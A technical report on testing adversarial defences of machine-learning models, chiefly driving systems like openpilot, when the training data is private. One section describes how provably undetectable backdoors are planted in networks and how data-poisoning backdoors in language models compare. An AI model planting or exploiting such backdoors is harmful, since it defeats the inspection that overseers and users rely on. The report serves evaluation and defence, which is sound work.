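# Evaluating adversarial defences when the target model's training data is unavailable

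## What a defence test measures and where training data enters

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. It might be a photograph with faint noise added, a van with a printed patch on its back, or a chatbot question with a string of odd characters at the end. A defence is anything the model's owner does to counter such inputs, such as training the model differently, filtering inputs before they reach it, or adding a detector that rejects suspicious ones. To test a defence, an evaluator attacks the defended model and counts how often it still gives the right answer.

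Academic tests usually run on models trained on public datasets, so the evaluator can use the same data as the developer. Companies mostly keep the training data of deployed models private, whether they publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), sell access to it over the internet or build it into a car. In this report, the target model is the deployed model whose defence is under test, and the withheld training data is the data that outsiders cannot inspect, sample or reuse. Without this data, some parts of a defence test no longer work, but others are unaffected.

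### Robust accuracy

Any claim of robustness assumes a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and which changes to the input the attacker may make. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead, in metres, from a camera picture of the road. The attacker knows the model's weights and may print any pattern on a panel covering the rear of that car, but may change nothing else in the scene. An estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 5 metres. If an evaluator has 100 road pictures with measured distances, the model's robust accuracy on them is the share for which no permitted pattern makes the estimate wrong.

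In general, write $f$ for the model together with its defence, $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes, $D$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and true answers $y$ that the system meets in use, and $\tau$ for the tolerance. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta,D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,|f(x+\delta)-y|\le\tau\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\,\Big].$$

Because the definition says "for every", robust accuracy lets the attacker pick the worst change separately for each picture. Ordinary accuracy concerns $x$ alone, and a test in fog or rain averages over a few fixed disturbances. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses the same definition for models that name a class. Their answers are either right or wrong, so $\tau$ is not needed. Ordinary and robust accuracy can differ widely. The top entry shown in the paper for CIFAR-10,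 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, got 92.23% of untouched pictures right and at most 66.56% once an attacker could move every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

The training set does not appear in the formula. Training determines the weights of $f$, but once they are fixed, $f$ is a function from pictures to numbers, and two models with identical weights have identical robust accuracy even if they learned from different data. Academic benchmarks obscure this because their training and test pictures usually come from the same collection, so $D$ and the training distribution look identical. For a car on the road, they can differ. $D$ is the traffic the car will meet, and the maker's training set is at best a large sample of something similar. An outsider without that set lacks a convenient source of test pictures, but the quantity to be measured is the same.

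### Static and adaptive attacks

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. For the usual limits on pixel changes the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Evaluators therefore run attacks. An attack is a search for a harmful change, typically by following the gradient: the evaluator calculates from the weights which small change to each pixel would increase the error most, makes that change, and repeats. If the search succeeds, the model is wrong on that input and there is nothing to argue about. If it fails, a better search might still have succeeded. An attack thus gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a flattering one. (Certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change alters the output, bound it from below.)

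In the example of the 100 road pictures, with made-up numbers, the undefended model is within 5 metres on 95 of them. An attack finds patterns that break 60 of those 95, so robust accuracy is at most 35%. The owner then adds an input filter, a slight blur that does not reduce accuracy on untouched pictures. The evaluator replays the 60 saved patterns through the blur, and only 15 still work, which puts robust accuracy at 80%. This is a static attack, because the evaluator computed the patterns against the undefended model and only replayed them against the defended one. An attacker who knows about the blur would look for patterns that survive it, by taking the gradient through the blur and the model together. If this adaptive attack breaks 55 pictures, robust accuracy is at most 40%, and there is no longer evidence that the filter gained 45 points.

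Such results are common enough to have shaped how the field tests defences. Croce and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have broken several defences that had looked robust, and that better adaptive attacks later broke many defences whose own designers had tried adaptive tests. They therefore exclude from their leaderboard defences that have zero gradients, add randomness, or run an optimisation loop on every input, because these often make the gradient search harder without making the model much more robust. For example, the gradient through a filter that rounds pixel values is zero almost everywhere, so a naive attack stalls whether or not the model has become any harder to fool.

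In the worked example the evaluator needed the weights, the filter and 100 pictures with known distances. The training data played no part.

### The steps that use training data

An evaluator who did have the training data would use it at five points.

1. Fitting or retraining a defence. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered during training to cause the largest error, needs inputs to alter, and so does a filter that has to learn what clean pictures look like. Without the withheld data the evaluator has to turn to a substitute dataset, and the retrained model may then differ from the target model for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. This is the most serious loss of the five, since $f$ itself changes.

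2. Setting a detector's threshold. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects everything above a cut-off, which the owner might choose so that one clean frame in a thousand gets rejected. At 20 frames a second that is already a false alarm every 50 seconds. An evaluator who sets the cut-off on sunny motorway pictures, for a car that also drives at night, will get both the false alarms and the missed attacks wrong. Fresh recordings from ordinary use would serve as well as training data here, unless the score itself measures how far an input lies from the training examples.

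3. Checking that the model did not train on the test inputs. Models often do better on examples they have trained on, so a contaminated test can overstate accuracy, with or without an attacker. The owner can set some data aside in advance. An outsider cannot look inside the training set, but can record new inputs after the weights came out, which settles the matter for those inputs.

4. Building a stand-in model. When the weights are closed, an evaluator can train a model to imitate the target model, compute attacks on the imitation and try them on the original. Training data close to the target model's own would normally make the imitation better. It is not indispensable, because the evaluator can also collect pictures and label them with the target model's outputs.

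5. Explaining why a defence works. Robust accuracy is a number, and it does not settle whether the credit belongs to the defence, to the data or to the network's design. Separating these means retraining with one of them changed at a time. An outsider without the data can show that a defence holds on the present model and still have little basis for predicting whether it will hold on the next one.

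### Kinds of access

For a defence test, it is better to ask about each kind of access separately than to call a model "open" or "closed", because a model can allow some kinds of access and not others.

Access to the weights is the most useful, because it lets an evaluator run any number of gradient attacks, including adaptive ones, with little effort. If a service returns only its answers and scores, such as a confidence or a distance, the evaluator can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly over many queries and seeing how the score moves. If it returns only final outputs, each query shows only whether the answer flipped, so the search is slower and weaker. Poor access to the model therefore makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and colleagues point to a leaderboard built on RayS, one of the best attacks that use only final outputs, and find that its robust accuracies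 tend to be too high, even compared with the figures in the defences' own papers.

An evaluator can test a physical product directly, for example by putting an object in front of a car's camera and watching whether the car brakes. This tests the radar and control software as well as the network, so it comes closest to what matters on the road. However, the evaluator can run only a few trials and learns little about which component failed.

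Access to training data is independent of all these. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that Nvidia released the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 1 and the code for running it, but neither the 80,000 hours of curated training data nor the training recipe. An outsider can attack Alpamayo 1 with exact gradients but cannot reproduce its training. KE:SAI released a much smaller camera-only model with its full recipe, which takes under a day on one machine with eight H100 processors. For a model like that, retraining a defence and comparing the result with the original takes about a day.

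### openpilot

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai, is an unusually clear example of mixed access among driving systems in everyday use. Owners fit a small camera device to their existing car, and the software steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. More than 30,000 drivers use it, by the company's count, in over 350 vehicle models, as reported in TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. The distance to the car ahead is a current safety concern for the system. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported in September that the US road-safety regulator was investigating five crashes into stopped vehicles, in which three people died and 11 were injured. The investigation concerns ordinary failures with no attacker involved, and the regulator is examining whether the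 system was active in each crash and how well it and its safeguards performed.

comma.ai publishes the driving software under the permissive MIT licence, together with the weights of the driving model. The project's front page, *openpilot*, also explains where the training data comes from: by default each device uploads its road-camera video, location and vehicle signals to comma.ai, which trains on them and acquires a perpetual right to use them. Most of that collection stays private. The public exceptions include comma2k19, a set of about 33 hours of California motorway driving, and *openpilot 0.10*, a 2025 release post, announced 3,000 hours of signals from cars' internal networks, which contain no pictures. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an unofficial study on a personal site, located the model files in the public repository but no code for training the simulator behind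 them.

Much testing is possible with a model's weights but without its training data. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) tested an older version of openpilot, whose network, Supercombo, predicted the path, the lanes and the distance to the car ahead. They disabled the radar, fed the network driving images from the simulator CARLA in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and compared the system's estimated distance with the true distance from the simulator. They call Supercombo proprietary, which fairly describes how comma.ai made it, but they could still run it on any image they chose.

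Since then, comma.ai has greatly changed how it trains its models. The company's 2026 release post, *openpilot 0.11*, describes two steps. The first trains a world model, a large network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and the car's movements, and so works as a driving simulator. It has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, more than a thousand times the length of comma2k19. The second trains a small network, the driving policy, inside this simulator. The policy steers and accelerates, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy learns to copy the actions that the world model outputs. During training, the world model also receives future frames from the recording, so it can output actions that bring a straying car back to the human driver's path.

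The policy learns from generated scenes, and those scenes depend on what earlier versions of the same policy did. An outsider who obtained all 2.5 million minutes of video would therefore still have to rebuild the world model before retraining the policy the way comma.ai does. The method is public in some detail. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes, for instance, how noise added during training limits the picture-processing network's output to roughly 700 bits, so that the policy cannot exploit flaws in the simulated pictures. This limit might also affect how the policy responds to adversarial patterns, but testing that properly would mean retraining without it.

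comma.ai can also check its models on data it knows to be unseen. Goff and colleagues used 1,500 one-minute segments that they had held out of training. Outsiders who test on comma2k19 have no such assurance, since the recordings are comma.ai's own and may have gone into training. The same experiment is a warning about the choice of $\tau$ and of what counts as wrong. A policy trained only to imitate recorded driving had the lowest path error on the held-out segments, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for two policies trained in simulators, but it passed only 5 of 24 simulated lane-centring tests, where both of the others passed all 24. An attack that moves the predicted path on a recorded frame therefore says only a limited amount about where the car would go.

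The version and driving mode also matter for the distance to the car ahead. In the release described in *openpilot 0.10*, Chill mode still controlled speed with a conventional rule based on the detected car ahead, while Experimental mode left speed to the learned policy. By *openpilot 0.11*, the network still produced an estimate for the car ahead, but the learned policy used it only as a fallback, and it was otherwise used for the display. *openpilot 0.10* also reports that comma.ai had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames when training the car-ahead output, and that it cut this to 52% to improve the detection of stopped cars. No outsider could have learned this from the weights, so an evaluator who found that output easy to fool at low speed would have had good reason to suspect the training data but no way to check.

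## Results that hold whatever the model was trained on

Robust accuracy depends on a model's weights, however they were produced, so a failure that an attack finds in openpilot's network is real whatever comma.ai's private recordings contain. A proof of robustness can also hold regardless of the training data, but it is much harder to get.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

A successful attack proves that a defence failed only if the attack is valid. The evaluator has to confirm that the threat model allows the change, that the recorded distance between the original and altered images is correct, and that the altered image went through the whole deployed system, including any filter.

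Because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, evaluators run several attacks and count the image as broken if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack, which Croce and colleagues use for their leaderboard, runs four in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The last uses only the model's outputs, so it can still succeed where gradients are useless. Adding an attack never raises the upper bound on robust accuracy and may lower it.

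Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 frames at random from a large collection of driving video with measured distances, and the attacks break 620 of them. The 620 include any frames the model gets wrong without an attack, since leaving a frame unchanged is also allowed. Only the other 380 can be robust, so robust accuracy on this sample is at most 38%. It could be as low as zero unless the evaluator has certificates. Certificates for 50 of the 380 frames would raise the lower bound to 5%. Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because they often understate robustness badly, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. An outsider testing a shipped model usually has to assume it was not trained that way.

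### From the sample to other traffic

The 38% was measured on 1,000 frames. If they are independent draws from a distribution $D$, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all frames in $D$ that would survive these attacks runs from 35.0% to 41.1%. Only the upper end applies to robust accuracy, because a better attack could still succeed on frames that survived these. The evaluator can therefore say with 97.5% confidence that robust accuracy on $D$ is at most 41.1%. This holds even if the evaluator tuned the attacks on the same frames. The number of truly robust frames in the sample depends only on the model and the allowed changes, so tuning can only lower the count of survivors towards it.

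But video frames are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 frames come from 50 drives, 20 from each, and the correlation between frames of the same drive is 0.3. By the usual formula $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, with $n=1000$, $m=20$ and $\rho=0.3$, they carry about as much information as 149 independent frames, and the interval widens to roughly 30% to 46%. Narrowing it would take more drives, because more frames from the same drives would hardly help.

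All of this concerns $D$, the source of the test frames. The car will meet some other distribution, $D'$. The standard way to carry the bound across is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event $A$:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,D')=\sup_A |D(A)-D'(A)|.$$

"No allowed change makes the model wrong on this frame" is one such event, so

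$$|\mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta,D)-\mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta,D')|\le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,D').$$

If the distributions of the test frames and the new traffic differ by at most 0.1, robust accuracy in the new traffic is at most 41.1% plus 10 points, or about 51%. Without the allowance for sampling error, the limit would be 48%. This limit does not depend on the training distribution, so an outsider with good test frames can calculate it as well as comma.ai can.

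The bound allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between the two distributions falls on frames that decide the result, but often at least some of it falls on other frames. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting when models for tabular data start to fail, points out that tests of the inputs alone also flag benign shifts, where the data changes but accuracy does not. Different road signs in the background could push the total variation distance close to 1 without changing the distance estimates.

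A greater difficulty is that nobody can confirm the 0.1 from data. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) proved that for continuous data, without further assumptions, any valid 95% upper confidence bound on total variation distance must equal 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the two distributions are identical, the data is one-dimensional and the samples are enormous. Two samples from continuous distributions never share a point, so they are always compatible with distributions that do not overlap.

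Digital pictures take only finitely many values, but there are too many for this to help much. Hore and Barber cite earlier work showing that, with $K$ possible values, even testing whether two distributions are identical or a fixed distance apart takes on the order of $K^{2/3}$ samples. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible values.

Lower bounds on the distance are easier to establish. If 30% of the traffic in use is at night but only 5% of the test frames are, the distance is at least 0.25, and the evaluator has to drop the assumed distance of 0.1. A sample can therefore refute the assumption but not confirm it. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) took a similar position earlier, and gave lower bounds that can be estimated because the distance itself generally can't be.

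Hore and Barber's remedy is to add the same random noise to both samples and compare the blurred versions. They can bound this blurred distance from above and below without assumptions. But blurring never increases the distance and can reduce it, so the original distance may be large even when the blurred one is small, and a network may react to the fine detail that the noise hides.

In practice, the evaluator has to get the 0.1 from knowledge of how the frames arose. Suppose the evaluator has good reason to believe that 90% of the traffic in use is just like the test source and the other 10% is of a kind the test source lacks, such as snow. The distance is then at most 0.1. The bound also improves a little, since robust accuracy is at most 0.9 × 41.1% plus 10%, or 47%. Collecting fresh frames from the traffic in question would be better, because it removes the need for the assumption.

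### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for proving a lower bound on a large network's robust accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise. At that time, exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Smoothing instead treats the classifier as a black box, using only the classes it returns for input images.

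1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.25$ is about 64 of the usual 255 steps, which is very visible noise.

2. Run the model on each copy and take a majority vote. The winning answer is the answer of a new model, the smoothed model.

3. With fresh copies, calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that the original model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the answer and another 100,000 to calculate $p$ with 99.9% confidence.

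4. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean length is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Otherwise, abstain.

An attacker who shifts the picture by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all possible models, the winning answer loses the most votes in one whose answers change across a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that model, the probability of the winning answer falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Because the argument covers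 the worst possible model, it needs no assumptions about the network's design or training.

For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so $R$ is 0.32. About 930 of 1,000 noisy copies have to agree to establish $p=0.9$ with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes around 100,000 copies even if they all agree, so with $\sigma=0.25$ the method does not certify radii much beyond 1.

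Within a radius of 0.32, an attacker can change one colour value by 82 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 8 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, each can change by only a fifth of a step. If a printed panel on the back of a car covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value there by 50 steps, the change has a Euclidean length of 17, more than fifty times $R$. The certificate is still true, but it does not cover this attack, which is the one the evaluator of a driving system most wants to rule out.

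The method also works for a distance estimate. The evaluator takes a frame whose true distance is known and checks whether the model's estimate on each noisy copy is within 5 metres of it. The smoothed model here reports the median estimate over noisy copies. If $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that the estimate on a noisy copy is within 5 metres, and $p$ exceeds one half, then the median also stays within 5 metres for every change to the frame shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

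Smoothing suits an outside evaluator because it needs only queries, and it works even on a service that returns only final answers. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed model. The shipped model, which classifies the image once and without noise, could fail after a tiny change even if 90% of the noisy copies are classified correctly. If smoothing certifies 300 of the 1,000 frames, the smoothed model's robust accuracy on the sample is at least 30% for that radius, give or take the one frame in 1,000 on which the confidence bound may have failed. The evaluator cannot combine this figure with the 38% from the attacks into a range for a single model, because the attacks targeted the shipped model.

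The maker would have to deploy the smoothed model to benefit from the certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on a consumer graphics card of the time. Classifying a picture without certifying it was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of the picture. But at 100 copies per frame, a camera system that handles 20 frames a second would still have to run its network 2,000 times a second.

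The theorem holds whatever the training data, but the training data affects how useful it is. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high noise levels, noisy photographs have almost nothing in common with clean ones, so a network trained only on clean photographs may not recognise them. They therefore trained their models on noisy pictures. Even so, the best smoothed models were certifiably right on only 49% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 0.5, and on 12% at radius 3. A shipped model without such training may abstain most of the time, unless someone puts a denoiser in front of it. If it does, the lower bound is true but too close to zero to be useful.

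Smoothing also helps a little with the problem of changed traffic. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the inputs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If that distance is $\epsilon$, the model's accuracy on noisy copies falls by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$, where $\psi$ bounds how quickly two noise distributions separate as their centres move apart. For Gaussian noise, $\psi(\epsilon)=2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$, so with $\sigma=0.25$ an average shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. The paper also applies the bound to changes of colour. A bound based on pixel distances gives no useful guarantee for a move from day to night, because nearly every pixel changes by a large amount.

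### Backdoors that no inspection can find

An evaluator who has the weights cannot always improve on attacks or noise by inspecting the network to rule out hidden failures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a trainer who plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

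"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier without being detectable to an evaluator who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a small circuit that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and controls the model's output when the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on this assumption. However, someone with access to the weights might well notice a circuit for checking signatures.

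The construction for evaluators who have the weights covers a narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden direction in it. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the network's answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for networks with the common ReLU activation, relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

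In both versions, the trainer follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof of undetectability therefore holds even if the evaluator has the weights and all the training data, so having the data would not help an outsider detect this kind of backdoor.

If an undetectable backdoor exists for a training algorithm whose honest models have no adversarial inputs, every input to a backdoored model has a harmful change nearby. An efficient robustness test must approve the backdoored models about as often as the honest ones, or it could be used to tell them apart. An efficient test that never approves a fragile model must therefore reject nearly all the robust ones too. Smoothing is compatible with this result because it certifies the smoothed model, not the one that was shipped. Confidence in the shipped model would have to come from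 evidence about how the maker trained it, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that this evidence would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

The argument requires a backdoor for the training algorithm in question, and the 2022 paper provides one that remains undetectable when the weights are inspected only for its one-hidden-layer networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the version based on lattice problems, an efficient attacker without the key can find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. Such an attack would have to work on the honest networks too, since otherwise it would reveal which networks had the backdoor. The honest networks were therefore never robust, so the backdoor did not prevent anyone from certifying them as robust.

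Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness and extend the result to deep networks. Even an evaluator with unlimited computing power cannot detect their backdoor, except with a small probability that shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. With the key, an attacker can cause a different kind of failure by finding two inputs, possibly very different, that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find comparable pairs without the key. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Most image networks train their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) brings the 2022 approach closer to ordinary practice, with backdoors in convolutional and transformer classifiers. No equally strong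 proof yet exists for a large driving network with fully trained layers, but it would be unwise to base a safety case on that.

A backdoor is easier to defend against if it was installed through poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. If it succeeds, a defender with equally many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can repeat the procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule.

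Kaneko's argument does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender has the labelled examples, which the weights alone do not provide. The defender might get them by probing the model or analysing an incident. For poisoning, the missing training data is a real loss because it would contain the poisoned examples, though perhaps without any sign of which ones they were.

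### What backdoor defences need instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the 2022 result with methods that provably clean a model of backdoors without trying to detect them. The methods build on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ reliably, a user picks a random $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the majority answer. No single input determines the answer, because every query is randomised.

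A backdoored model also has to be right on most ordinary inputs, or the customer would reject it. Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To find the answer for a suspicious input, the method picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. It queries the model at both points, extrapolates from the two answers to the suspicious input, and takes the median over many repetitions. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input dimensions, and the method needs no labelled examples. However, it loses precision, since in the basic version errors grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. The paper has similar results for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, though for functions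 of yes-or-no inputs the method needs some fresh labelled examples.

Smoothing does not give this protection because it evaluates the model at points close to the suspicious input. A malicious trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on average accuracy, which would make the smoothed answer stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had recognised a related limit in 2022. They noted that averaging over noise neutralises backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plant one that needs larger changes.

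The 2024 methods need only query access to the model and no training data. However, the defender must know the distribution of inputs or be able to sample from it, and the true answers must have a simple mathematical form. The paper also proves that no such defence can work for every distribution. The defender can check that the model is accurate on average with a modest number of labelled samples, but generally has to assume that the true answers have the required form. Nobody knows such a form for the distance to a car as a function of pixel values, so for driving models the paper shows only that a backdoor can, in principle, be removed without being detected.

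Defences that people have built tend to require more data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Many of the defences assume access to clean training data. The survey calls this unrealistic for models that circulate publicly, for example through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because people who download a model usually never see its training set. It recommends defences that need only other samples from the same distribution. That is a weaker requirement, but an outsider would first have to know what the distribution was for a model like openpilot's.

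Nearly 60% of the defences in the survey work on a finished model, so an outsider could try them. Another third change the training process, which an outsider can't do without the data. The evidence for all of them is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Only about 58% consider an attacker who adapts to the defence, and over 73% rely on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with representative defences on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Several defences did well on MNIST, but on ImageNet most either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. Each defence was run with its default settings, so some might have worked with careful tuning. Meta-Sift did work on ImageNet, keeping accuracy at about 71% and reducing the attacks' success rate to under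 1%. But it is one of the few defences that act before training begins, while the defender still controls the dataset, so an outsider with a finished model cannot use it.

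## Measuring robustness on substitute test data

An outside evaluator who attacks a released model has to choose which images to attack it on. A random sample of the images the model processes in use would be best. Without one, the evaluator has to use a substitute dataset, such as public driving video from another country or another camera. This substitution changes $D$, the source of the test images, but not the model.

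The evaluator may want to know the level of robust accuracy, for instance whether the model withstands an attack on 60% of frames or on 30%. An evaluator who is choosing between two defences may only need to know how they rank. Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the ranking of defences stays fairly similar from one dataset to another, while the level of robust accuracy transfers badly.

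### Level and ranking

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 test set and three variants of it and allowing the same perturbations each time. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new photographs from the same source, CINIC-10 includes photographs from a different source, and CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur and simulated weather to the original images. Models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were also more robust on the variants. Croce and colleagues call the correlation clear but give no coefficient, and all the models used one of two closely related network designs.

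*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this on a much larger scale, with 706 models and 23 shifts. Eight shifts were natural, such as new photographs, drawings of the same objects or unusual camera angles. The other 15 were artificial, such as fog and motion blur, each at five strengths. Robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 models trained against small changes to every colour value, and by 27 points for ImageNet models. The drop depended heavily on the shift. For the CIFAR-10 models, it was 30 points in artificial fog and 38 points on artistic renderings.

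The best of these CIFAR-10 models fell from 70.7% robust accuracy on the original test set to an average of 44.4% over the shifts. The weakest of the 20 listed in the paper fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Both kept about 60% of their robust accuracy, but the gap between them shrank from 27 points to 19. So an evaluator who measures a 27-point advantage for one defence over another on a substitute dataset should not expect the same advantage in deployment.

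The ranking was more stable. For most shifts, a linear fit to the models' scores explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on the shifted pictures. The fit was worse for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renderings, and worse still when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models. This is a problem in practice because people usually have to choose between good defences.

For example, a model trained with the HAT method scored 60.9% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 60.1% for a rival method, AWP. Averaged over the shifts, the HAT model scored lower, with 35.1% against 38.2%. Its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average drop was 9. Three other models trained with HAT did not have this problem, so Li and colleagues suspect a detail of the implementation or the training run. An outsider could not spot such a detail in a private model, and would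 find the weakness only by testing on noisy pictures.

The encouraging result about rankings has three limits. First, Li and colleagues compared separately trained models and excluded most input filters, so their results are poor evidence for comparing two filters on the same network. Second, they found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 between ordinary accuracy on the original pictures and robust accuracy on the shifted ones, so a ranking by ordinary accuracy is no substitute for one by robust accuracy. Third, nobody chose these shifts to make a particular model fail, whereas an attacker can choose the shift, for example by waiting for fog before putting a patch on a van. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of ordinary accuracy, notes that the relationship between original and shifted accuracy can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models picks the shift.

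### Similar-looking data

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several kinds of picture and attacked them on a kind left out of training. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and altered versions of a picture.

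| Dataset | Adversarial training: familiar → unseen kind | TRADES: familiar → unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 76.0% → 56.7% | 79.9% → 58.0% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 52.3% → 34.0% | 54.5% → 35.8% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 58.8% → 47.1% | 63.0% → 52.8% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9% → 4.0% | 58.6% → 5.5% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 83.3% → 61.0% | 85.9% → 67.6% |

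TRADES did better in every comparison, so the ranking held, but it covers only two methods, and some of the differences on unseen data are within the variation between training runs. Robust accuracy fell by 10 to 53 points. In the hospital data, the adversarially trained model's ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 points at the new hospital, from 95.3% to 91.4%, while its robust accuracy fell by 22. An evaluator who checked only ordinary accuracy on the substitute data would have missed the loss of robustness.

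An evaluator may not be able to choose a good substitute dataset by how closely it resembles the real inputs. Alhamoud and colleagues measured visual similarity between the four kinds of picture in PACS using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure that compares the features a pretrained network extracts from two sets of pictures. They trained smoothed models on three kinds at a time and measured how much the certified radius shrank on the fourth. Photographs were the least similar to the other kinds, yet robustness carried over to them best. For shifts in the picture's position, the average certified radius was larger on the unseen photographs than on the pictures the model had trained on.

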